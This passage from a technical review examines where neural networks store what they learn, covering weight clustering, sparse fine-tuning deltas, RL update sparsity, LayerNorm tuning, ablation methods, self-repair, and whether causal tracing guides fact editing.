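They then edited one matrix in the MLP of layer 10. Most of the edits change the cluster means c and keep L fixed, but the last changes L instead.

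| Edit | Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | SmolLM2-135M, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (clustered model) | 9.08 | 27.52 |
| New random means in the original order | 9.17 | 28.35 |
| New random means in random order | 9.76 | 43.92 |
| Order kept, all means shifted so that some change sign | 9.13 | 27.53 |
| Signs kept, order scrambled | 9.56 | 36.58 |
| Original means swapped at random | 20.67 | 3,151 |
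| Order kept, means spread much further apart | 1,160 | 31.51 |
| The same, with the original mean and variance restored | 9.09 | 27.8 |
| Weights shuffled across the whole matrix | 9.82 | 43.02 |

The shuffle in the last row is a useful baseline because it destroys everything the matrix had learned except the distribution of its values. It raised Llama's perplexity by 0.74. New means in random order raised it by almost as much, but new means in the original order raised it by only 0.09, so keeping the original order preserves most of what this matrix contributes.

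Some edits did far more damage than the shuffle, so they must do more than remove information. Most weights belong to clusters near zero. Swapping the cluster means gives some of these large clusters extreme values and raises the variance of Llama's matrix more than fivefold. The matrix then adds a large wrong signal. This swap reduced Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, from 68.2% to 24.5%, which is no better than guessing. Aizpurua and colleagues conclude that breaking the order destroys factual knowledge. But they changed only one matrix in one layer, so any facts stored elsewhere remained, even if the model could no longer use them.

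Keeping the order of the weights isn't enough to preserve performance if their variance changes. Spreading the means further apart increased the variance of Llama's matrix 55-fold and ruined the model, though every weight kept its rank. Restoring the mean and variance repaired nearly all the damage.

Aizpurua and colleagues also argue that order matters more than sign, but their evidence for this is weaker. Shifting all the means flips the signs of only those weights close to zero. In Llama, the shift was about half a standard deviation, so large weights kept their signs. The edit that scrambled the order but kept the signs also more than tripled the variance. Doubling every weight in the matrix, which preserves both order and signs, gave Llama a perplexity of 9.59, about the same as the 9.56 from scrambling. But in SmolLM2, scrambling did more harm than doubling (a perplexity of 36.58 compared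 with 30.58).

Early layers behave differently. In layer 1 of Llama, Aizpurua and colleagues report a perplexity of 9.64 when they kept the signs and scrambled the order, and 117.39 when they kept the order and shifted the means. They nevertheless write that in every layer they tested, breaking the order did more damage than preserving it.

Editing many layers at once is a harder test. When the means were replaced with ordered random values and the mean and variance were corrected each time, Llama's perplexity stayed within 1.6 times its baseline until 56% of the network had been edited. SmolLM2 collapsed completely when about two thirds of it had been edited. Without the correction, editing two blocks ruined every model.

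They also rebuilt the cluster means of every matrix in smaller models using only their order, mean and variance. This multiplied perplexity by 2.4 in a tiny RMSNorm transformer they had trained briefly, but by 6,266 in GPT-2 and by 1.8 million in SmolLM2. So these three properties can't replace the learned values throughout either pretrained model, even when every weight stays in its original cluster.

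### Training by rearranging random weights

The clustering experiments change the weight values of a trained network but keep their order. Qiu and Suda (2020), in *Train-by-Reconnect*, trained networks in which only the order could change. They had noticed that the sorted incoming weights of each neuron in a trained layer looked almost identical from neuron to neuron. This shows that trained neurons in a layer differ mainly in where their large and small weights are. It doesn't show that training stores everything in the order, because the sorted weights of untrained neurons would look alike too.

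The LaPerm method keeps a sorted copy of each neuron's random initial weights. An ordinary optimiser trains the network for k steps, and LaPerm then replaces each neuron's trained weights with its initial values, arranged in the same rank order. If a neuron starts with (0.1, 0.4, −0.3) and the optimiser changes this to (0.9, −0.2, 0.5), the neuron continues with (0.4, −0.3, 0.1). At the end of training, each neuron still has its initial values, but in different positions.

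LaPerm's error on MNIST was about 0.24%, slightly lower than with the optimiser Adam alone. On CIFAR-10, it was usually slightly worse than Adam. These networks needed no further training after the last rearrangement, so random values in learned positions were enough for the tasks. With LaPerm, a small ResNet with 70% of its initial weights set to zero did about as well as a full one trained with Adam, because LaPerm could move the zeros to where they did the least harm.

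In the extreme case, all the non-zero weights have the same value, and training can only decide which inputs each neuron uses. A network with no hidden layers reached about 85.5% accuracy on MNIST when 40% of its weights were zero and the rest were 0.08. A network with two hidden layers reached about 53%, or 78% with a better choice of how many weights to remove from each layer.

Even when the values are fixed, the order of a neuron's weights can contain a lot of information. A neuron with 576 different weights has 576! possible orders, which can encode about 7.7 bits per weight. A mask provides at most 1 bit per weight, and a mask with signs about 1.6. LaPerm shows that training doesn't need to tune exact values, but it still adjusts a great deal by reordering the weights.

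The method also relies on exact values during training, since an ordinary optimiser has to find each new order. Rearranging after every step worked badly, probably because one step seldom changes the order enough. Leaving 2,000 steps between rearrangements gave a higher final accuracy, but during training accuracy dropped sharply at each rearrangement and then recovered. The optimiser had therefore learned something between rearrangements that the order didn't capture. Qiu and Suda limit their claims to classification, and they tested only small image datasets.

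### Statistics that speed up later training

The mean and variance of a weight matrix are only two numbers, so they can't encode a complex ability. A network with weights drawn at random from a trained network's weight distribution would perform at chance, though it might learn faster than one with ordinary random weights.

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained networks on medical images, starting from random weights with the same mean and variance as those of a network trained on ImageNet. These networks converged faster than networks started from the usual random weights. Drawing from the full distribution of trained values, or shuffling the trained weights, gave very similar speeds. Raghu and colleagues suggest that any further improvement would have to come from correlations between weights.

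*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* uses a network initialised with only the mean and variance of the pretrained weights as a control. If a network with the pretrained weights themselves does better, the difference should come from reusing features. On language tasks, *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) gave each parameter matrix the mean and standard deviation it had in a model trained on simple artificial tasks. After fine-tuning, this achieved on average 39% of the benefit of pretraining on real text. The normalisation layer before attention was particularly important. Its scale parameter γ affects the size of both queries and keys, so a better average value may give the attention scores a better scale from the start.

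Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, studied the correlations that Raghu and colleagues had left out. They trained networks on images with random labels, so there was no real task to learn, and then on new images. The networks often trained faster on the new images than they would have from a random start. Larger weights could explain some of this speed-up, but it remained after the researchers scaled the weights back to their initial overall size.

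The explanation is the covariance of the first layer's weights, which describes how the weights within a filter vary together. When the labels are random and the starting weights favour no direction, only the images distinguish one direction from another. Maennel and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed inputs, the weights on average vary along the same main directions as the data. They also find approximately this pattern with real images, whether the labels are random or real.

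They then replaced the trained filters with random ones that had the same covariance. In a simple network with one convolutional layer, this reproduced almost the whole speed-up. None of the trained filters remained, so the benefit can't have come from particular learned features.

In a deeper network, filters were constructed directly from the statistics of the data, without first training on random labels. This improved the start of training, but the network still had to learn the task. After 100 training steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images was 31% with ordinary random weights, and 33%, 37% and 40% when the first one, two and three convolutional layers were constructed. After 1,000 steps, the advantage had shrunk to three points (56% compared with 53%).

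Training on random labels can also slow later learning. When it did, many neurons in the later layers stopped responding to new images, which left less of the network available for the new task. This effect was weaker in wider networks.

Matching the mean and variance doesn't always help either. Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026), in *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, trained two transformers that generate medical images by removing noise step by step. The score in the table measures how far the generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

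| Model | Ordinary random start | Pretrained mean and variance | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-L/16 | 41.27 | 62.64 | 32.34 |
| LDiT-XL/1 | 19.05 | 51.45 | 16.43 |

Pretraining on natural images helped both models, but starting from random weights that kept only the mean and variance of each set of pretrained weights was much worse than training from scratch. A variance that suits trained weights may not suit unrelated random ones. Georgiou and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the specific weight values and not their distribution. Their test rules out the mean and variance as the source of the benefit, but they didn't preserve correlations as Maennel and colleagues had done.

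In *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, Garbers and Oh (2026) examined the weight matrices of eleven pretrained GPT-2-type models and found similar patterns of size and singular values from layer to layer. They imitated these patterns in the random starting weights of a new model the size of GPT-2 Medium and trained it on about 6 billion tokens. Its perplexity was 22.24, compared with 21.68 from standard initialization. A version with more realistic sizes reached 21.93.

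They infer that a useful initialisation probably requires richer information about the pretrained weights. But they also initialised a model with actual weights from a Chinese GPT-2, except for the token embeddings, and its perplexity was again 21.68. Even the real weights gave no advantage on this measure, so the experiment can't show what the imitation lacked. Any early benefit may have faded by the end of training, as it did with the copied induction circuit. Each setup was run only once, so the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

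## Which weights carry what fine-tuning adds

In a fine-tuned network, researchers can look for the changes that matter by returning some of the weights to their pretrained values. If θ_pre stands for the pretrained weights and θ_ft for the fine-tuned ones, the experiments concern the difference, often called the delta:

δ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Suppose a unit has the pretrained weights (0.50, −0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and fine-tuning changes them to (0.51, −0.28, 0.19, 0.12). The change is δ = (0.01, 0.02, −0.01, 0.02), and for an input of four ones the output rises by 0.04, from 0.50 to 0.54. Dropping two entries of δ returns those two weights to their pretrained values. Keeping only the first and last entries gives a rise of 0.03, and keeping only the middle two gives 0.01. Doubling the kept entries changes these rises to 0.06 and 0.02, and the average doubled rise over all six possible pairs is 0.04,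 the same as with the full δ.

### Keeping a small part of the difference

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, on 13 language tasks and searched for a tiny set of changes that would be enough. Their grafted model has the weights

θ_pre + m ⊙ δ

where the mask m is 1 for weights that keep their fine-tuned values and 0 for the rest. They started from the weights that had moved furthest, then adjusted the mask for 100 gradient steps to lower the loss on the task. The weights themselves had no further training.

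Panigrahi and colleagues copied at most 0.01% of the fine-tuned weights, fewer than 8,500, into the pretrained model. The resulting "grafts" scored 92.4% on the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 92.3% for the fully fine-tuned model, and 78.0% on MNLI, compared with 81.8%. The paper reports that grafts keep over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. But MNLI has three possible answers, so guessing scores about 33%, and the MNLI graft keeps about 92% of the fine-tuned model's advantage over guessing.

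Later that year, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that found super weights, chose the weights at random in *Language Models are Super Mario*. Their method, DARE, drops each entry of δ with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. In models fine-tuned to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write code, dropping 90% of the entries did little harm, and a model with 70 billion parameters tolerated 99%. Without the rescaling, dropping 30% or 40% made the results noticeably worse.

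Their proof shows that DARE preserves the average output of each weight matrix. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues from the law of large numbers that the loss should then barely change. But a correct average isn't enough if single draws stray far from it, as they do with only four weights. For an input x, the standard deviation of the error in one output is

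√(p / (1 − p)) · √(Σ_j (δ_j x_j)²)

The first factor is 3 when p is 0.9 and about 10 when p is 0.99, so DARE should work only when the entries of δ are small. This fits the results, in which ordinary fine-tuning usually changed weights by less than 0.002. DARE failed in models that had continued pretraining on more text, where the changes reached about 0.03.

When Yu and colleagues instead set 10% of the full fine-tuned weights to zero, performance collapsed. They take this as further evidence that fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities the pretrained model already had. The collapse shows that the model needs its pretrained weights, but fine-tuning may still have added something new. One per cent of δ in a 70-billion-parameter model is 700 million numbers, which can hold a lot of information.

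### Many sets of changes can be enough

A carefully chosen 0.01% and a random 10% can both work because more than one set of changes can be enough. Dividing the entries of δ at random into ten equal groups gives ten random tenths that share no weights. If DARE works at p = 0.9, any one of these groups should be enough once its entries are multiplied by ten. Finding one small set that works therefore doesn't show that the skill is only in that set.

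Whether a tiny set of weights carries what fine-tuning adds depends on the training method. Panigrahi and colleagues found good sparse grafts after training with plain gradient descent, but not after training with AdamW unless they added a penalty on the total distance the weights moved. Grafting only the biases failed, so ordinary fine-tuning had not put the solution there. But the biases could learn the task when only they were trained from the start, scoring 87.8% on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, compared with 88.0% for training the whole model.

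*Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* applies both tests to two sizes of CLIP whose last six blocks were fine-tuned. One test resets a single type of weight, and the other keeps only that type. The earlier result for the MLPs on charts is part of a wider pattern.

| Task | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning (%) | Gain kept by value and output weights alone (%) | Gain kept by MLPs alone (%) | Points lost when value and output weights are reset | Points lost when MLPs are reset |
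|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 13.6 → 98.5 | 80.8 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Satellite images | 47.0 → 97.7 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Flowers | 78.7 → 99.0 | 54.7 | 86.2 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7 → 97.4 | 43.8 | 80.8 | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| Aircraft | 31.1 → 74.3 | 42.8 | 68.2 | 6.1 | 12.7 |

On charts, the two shares add up to about 180%, so the contributions of the two types of weight must overlap. Each type alone corrected the same 79% of the pretrained model's mistakes. On aircraft, the hardest task, this figure was only 25%, and resetting either type reduced performance more than on charts.

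Accuracy also doesn't measure the whole effect. Resetting the value and output weights left chart accuracy unchanged but reduced the correct class's average lead over the next-highest class from 7.6 to 6.1.

As a control, the study kept an equal number of randomly chosen changes in each layer. On charts, these recovered 56% of the improvement in loss, compared with 75% for the value and output weights, and they also did worse on every other task. So the choice of weights matters, but the random sets contained a sixth of the changes and the study didn't rescale them. Multiplying them by six, as DARE would have done, might have narrowed the gap.

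### Reinforcement learning and small subnetworks

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it usually produces its own answers and learns from their scores. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each kind of training. It counts DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps.

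The changed weights were spread over almost all the matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs with all the other weights frozen. One repeated run scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% when all weights could change. The other, which used DPO, averaged 41.9% on a set of reasoning tests, compared with 40.3%. The changed weights could therefore be trained alone, though the researchers could identify them only after a full run.

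The algorithm mattered less than the source of the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model itself had written left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left about 7% unchanged.

Much of this apparent sparsity comes from rounding. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a precision of two to three decimal digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that an update smaller than roughly |w|/256 usually leaves the stored value of a weight w unchanged. For a weight of 0.02, this threshold is about 0.00008. Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, typically 0.000003 in RL, so crossing the threshold would take some 26 steps in the same direction. The training software keeps a more precise 32-bit copy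 of the weights, in which these small steps add up. In five models, about 99% of the weights had non-zero gradients at each step, yet about 99% of the 16-bit values did not change. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise finds, in a 30-billion-parameter model, that the sparsity appears when the software converts the weights from 32 to 16 bits.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also object to the original count. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, but a weight near 0.001 can move to the next bfloat16 value and still count as unchanged. With a test suited to the format, Zhu and colleagues found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. RL still changed fewer weights, but the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They also cite Shenfeld, Pari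 and Agrawal (2025), who observed in *RL's Razor* that the sparsity mostly disappears when the weights are stored in 32 bits.

RL therefore updates nearly all the weights, but most of the updates are too small to change the stored 16-bit values. The finished model differs from its starting point only in the weights whose stored values changed, so those weights account for all of its improvement.

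Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because separate runs from the same model change many of the same weights. Across five runs with different data and algorithms, the overlap in one layer's query weights (those changed in both of two runs as a share of those changed in either) was 0.58, compared with 0.43 by chance. Rounding alone could produce some of this agreement, since smaller updates are enough to change small weights, and the same weights are small in every run. Their training experiments are better evidence. Updating only small weights outside a matrix's main directions closely tracked full training, while updating only the weights most aligned with those directions worked worst.

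Changing the optimiser shrinks the set of changed weights even further. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't enlarge the steps of weights with small gradients. Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% on six mathematics and science tests with SGD and 69.5% with AdamW. SGD changed about 0.01% of the weights, while AdamW changed about 9%. These counts again use the fixed tolerance, so they may miss changes to very small weights. Even so, the scores were nearly the same despite the large difference in how many weights changed, so that number is a poor guide to how much change the task required.

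Mukherjee and colleagues also suggested in 2025 that sparse updates may be why RL preserves a model's old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this and found that sparsity did not consistently predict forgetting. The KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task, was a much better predictor.

### Thirteen trained numbers

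An update can also be small in the sense that training adjusts very few numbers, even if those numbers alter many weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, change a weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V describe the two directions in which W stretches its inputs most, and each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and many matrices can share them. Thirteen numbers can therefore shift almost every weight in the model, but only along two directions per matrix. In the RL subnetworks, by contrast, few weights changed, but their changes spanned nearly all possible directions.

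The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after RL training on hard mathematics problems. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school students.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
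| 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On average, 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion, and 196 gave 87% of it.

The best-known result, 91% on GSM8K after training 13 parameters on GSM8K itself, is harder to interpret because its baseline is unclear. Morris and colleagues describe it as a rise from 76%, but elsewhere they give the model's score before fine-tuning as 88.2% and report 76.0% for a smaller model. The gain could be 15 points or about 3. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters reached 83%, so whether it improved the model at all also depends on which baseline is correct.

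Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning needs more parameters because it has to fit every token of the given answers, including details irrelevant to solving the problem, while RL learns only from whether the answer is right. Thirteen numbers can be enough, they propose, because the model already has the knowledge and needs only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. The numbers take up 26 bytes, which is hardly enough to hold a method for solving mathematics problems.

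The result also depends on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All the tests were in mathematics.

Such small updates also help in proving guarantees on test error, because a guarantee for fine-tuning can be based on just the few numbers that describe the update. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the 13-parameter method for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues had hoped to improve such guarantees with resettable layers.

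### Tuning only LayerNorm

A model can also learn a task when only the scale and shift parameters of LayerNorm, another small set, are trained. *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) proposed training these and freezing everything else. ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024), in *LayerNorm*, tested the idea on BERT-large by training 51,202 parameters (0.015% of the total). That number matches one LayerNorm in each of the 24 layers plus a small output layer. As a control, they trained the same number of randomly chosen parameters. The table gives results on held-out data, using F1 for MRPC and QQP and accuracy for the others.

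| Task | Everything trained (%) | LayerNorm trained (%) | Random parameters trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 91.4 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 85.6 | 82.9 | 81.1 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 87.7 | 83.6 | 83.9 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 92.4 | 91.3 | 84.9 |
| RTE (like MNLI, with far less data) | 76.5 | 74.0 | 60.7 |

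LayerNorm came close to full fine-tuning on most tasks, but on the three with the most training data the random parameters did almost as well or slightly better. LayerNorm had a large advantage only on MRPC and RTE, which have a few thousand training examples each. One LayerNorm parameter affects a whole feature, so it may have an effect in fewer training steps than a single weight in a large matrix.

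ValizadehAslani and Liang chose LayerNorm partly because it changed most during full fine-tuning, and partly because Kovaleva and colleagues had shown that BERT fails badly when some of its LayerNorm parameters are zeroed. Neither is a reliable reason to expect training LayerNorm alone to work. How far a parameter moves is a poor guide to its importance, and training OLMo's largest weights, on the theory that they mattered most, reduced its accuracy to chance.

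The success of LayerNorm tuning does not mean that ordinary fine-tuning stores its results in those parameters. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, keeping only the LayerNorm changes from full fine-tuning recovered none of the gain in accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL almost never changed normalisation parameters, though this too may be due to rounding. A scale parameter near 1 has to move by about 0.004 before its bfloat16 value changes, fifty times as far as a weight of 0.02.

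LayerNorm tuning is even weaker evidence of where pretraining stored its knowledge. The other 99.985% of BERT's parameters keep their pretrained values and still compute the features they learned from text, so LayerNorm only has to strengthen, weaken or shift the features that suit the new task. With frozen random weights, as in the BatchNorm-only ResNets, the same kind of training gave far worse results than training everything. In the random control, training 51,202 arbitrary parameters gave 89.8% on QNLI, but this doesn't show that pretraining had stored BERT's knowledge of English in those parameters.

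## Whether damage shows where an ability is stored

Researchers more often try to locate an ability by damaging the network. They overwrite some part of the network, C, find that an ability, A, has gone, and conclude that C stores A. In full, the argument runs:

1. Overwriting C ruins A.
2. The overwriting removed only what C had learned.
3. No other part of the network compensated for the change or broke down because of it.
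4. Therefore, C stores A.

Step 1 is an observation, though it depends on how the researcher measures A. For instance, without two of its super weights, OLMo-7B predicts text very badly but still answers most questions on a science test. Steps 2 and 3 are assumptions that are often false, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if they were true.

### What the replacement value adds

Later layers still need an input when C is removed, so researchers replace C's output with zeros, the output of new random weights, C's average output over many inputs (mean ablation), or C's output on another input chosen at random (resample ablation). Each replacement gives the later layers a different input, often one that never occurred in training.

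Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and a unit outputs 11 for the true ones and 9 for the false ones. A later layer subtracts 10 and treats the result as the log-odds that the statement is true, so an output of 11 gives a probability of 73%.

| Unit's output replaced by | Result in the later layer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact) | 1 if true, −1 if false | 0.31 |
| Its mean, 10 | always 0 | 0.69 |
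| 9 or 11 at random | 1 or −1, right half the time | 0.81 |
| 0 | always −10 | 5.00 |

All three replacements remove the same information, because none of them depends on whether the statement is true. But zeroing raises the loss about twelve times as much as using the mean, because it makes the later layer classify every statement as false with near-total confidence.

Ablating a component removes the information it carried, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls "deletion". Ablation can also cause extra harm, which the paper calls "spoofing", by making the model treat one input as if it were another or by putting it in a state that no training input produced.

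Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure the same problem on a scale. If m is the midpoint between a unit's values for a true and a false version of a statement, and Δ is the opposite version's value minus the normal one, then replacing the unit's value with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 is the normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. In the example, zeroing the unit gives a dose of −10 for true statements and +10 for false ones, so it reverses the signal for true statements and exaggerates it for false ones. In real models the dose varies from prompt to prompt, and the researcher doesn't choose it. Even replacing the unit's value with its mean, which is neutral on average, can give a large dose when the two versions of a statement produce nearly the same value.

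Li and Janson's remedy is optimal ablation, which replaces C's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the a that minimises the average of L(M_a(x), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction for input x, M_a(x) is its prediction when C always outputs a, and L measures the difference. The search for a*, the constant that does the least damage on average, starts from the mean and uses gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's damage is an average over the constants it might pick, and none of those does less than a*. Any extra damage from such a replacement must therefore be spoofing.

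"Optimal ablation for interpretability" tested optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that minimises the loss, on GPT-2 Small. The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the mean. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later layers wrong information about the input.

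The methods also rank the importance of parts differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from a more careful ablation, which replaces a part's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zeroing.

Optimal ablation also makes small circuits look better. When Li and Janson kept 1,000 of the model's connections for this task and ablated the rest, the loss was 62% lower with optimal constants than with means, and 88% lower than with resampling. Some of that improvement might come from the constants themselves, since Williams and colleagues showed that a network can learn a task through trained biases alone. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, stops adjusting the constants when the loss on separate examples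 no longer improves. This limits overfitting, but the constants could still help the model perform the task.

Optimal ablation also can't detect that a network depends on a learned constant. Fittschen and colleagues' previous-token head depends on the constant from the layer-0 MLP, but it works just as well when the MLP's output is replaced by its average, so optimal ablation would count the MLP as unnecessary for the head.

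### Self-repair

If later layers compensate for the loss of C, the damage is smaller than C's contribution. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the model's highest-scoring next token while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is the change in that score when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers' outputs change in response. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

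Compensation was strongest at middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. If an attention layer there adds 2 points to the score, ablating it lowers the score by only about 0.6. Part of the compensation came from later attention layers, which contributed more after the ablation. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's score but lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from a small drop that a part is unimportant.

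Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several models. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model made up the remaining 0.3, which is the amount of self-repair. This amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

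Some of this self-repair happens without any trained part reacting. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector in the residual stream, and the final normalisation layer then enlarges what remains. For one head in a small model, Rushing and Nanda found that this happened on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most when they resampled its output, 99% when they replaced it with its mean and 100% when they replaced it with zero. The choice of replacement therefore affects step 3 as well as step 2. They estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but they describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one passage and of the self-repair in another. They treat the figure as a rough indication.

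Redundancy can hide the importance of a whole group of parts. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads help copy the right name to the output in sentences like the one about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so testing each group separately understates its importance.

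Gong and colleagues prove that looking only at each part's activation, gradient and individual ablation cannot always distinguish a backup that does nothing in the intact model from an irrelevant part. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows when the main heads are missing. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance.

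"Backup" suggests that a part switches on when another fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it was already working against the other part. They found one or two neurons in each of four language models that carried about half of the signal for judging statements true or false, then varied that signal by degrees. If a later part switched on only in an emergency, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, it changed roughly in a straight line:

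contribution = baseline + slope × λ

Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation. Of the 81 later parts tested, 52 had a reliably negative slope, meaning they oppose the main signal, and 16 had a positive one. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the right answer's lead by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 once the main signal was strongly reversed. On this view, ablation removes the signal that such a part was opposing, and no other part takes over the role of the ablated one.

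Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation for the compensation unlikely. Ahmad and colleagues' evidence covers one task, at one token, and they chose parts whose weights favour or suppress words about truth. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to normalisation. However, they mostly swapped signals instead of removing them, and swapping doesn't necessarily shorten the vector.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that trained layers oppose each other in normal use. In five of the seven model families studied, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's contribution. The cosine similarity between the two contributions averaged about −0.2, whereas for unrelated vectors of that dimension it would be very close to 0. The pattern was absent early in training. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution,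 the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added something similar to what was missing, especially early in the network.

Step 3 can also fail in the other direction, when damage to one part disrupts other, intact parts, as happens when a super weight is removed.

### Parts an ability needs but that don't store it

Even if the replacement was harmless in itself and no other part reacted, C might do nothing more than keep the network running. The psychologist Richard Gregory made this point about brain damage in 1961 with the example of a radio. If removing a resistor makes the radio howl, the howl shows how the remaining circuit behaves without the resistor, not that the resistor's function is to suppress howling.

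In 2017, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried ablation on a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated the microprocessor of an early games console and removed its transistors one at a time while it started up three different video games. Some removals stopped all three games, many had no effect, and others stopped just one. Each transistor does a small part of some general operation, and a removal stopped just one game when only that game needed the operation at that point. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have wrongly concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, one of the three games. The games themselves were in the console's memory, so no transistor in the processor stored any of them.

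Damaging part of a neural network can remove an ability that is stored elsewhere. The layer-0 MLP is one such part, and a super weight may be another. In Peng and colleagues' small transformer, the query and key weights gave access to memories stored in other weights. Where the normalisation scale γ can be merged into the next weight matrix, the location is also partly arbitrary.

### Locating a fact and editing it

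If damage or a similar test shows where a network stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located the facts with causal tracing, which works in three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and save its activations.
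2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle". In their example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 92.3% to 0.1%.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, restoring the saved activations in a few neighbouring layers, and see how much of the probability returns.

They then used an editing method called ROME to change one MLP matrix so that the model would give a false answer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

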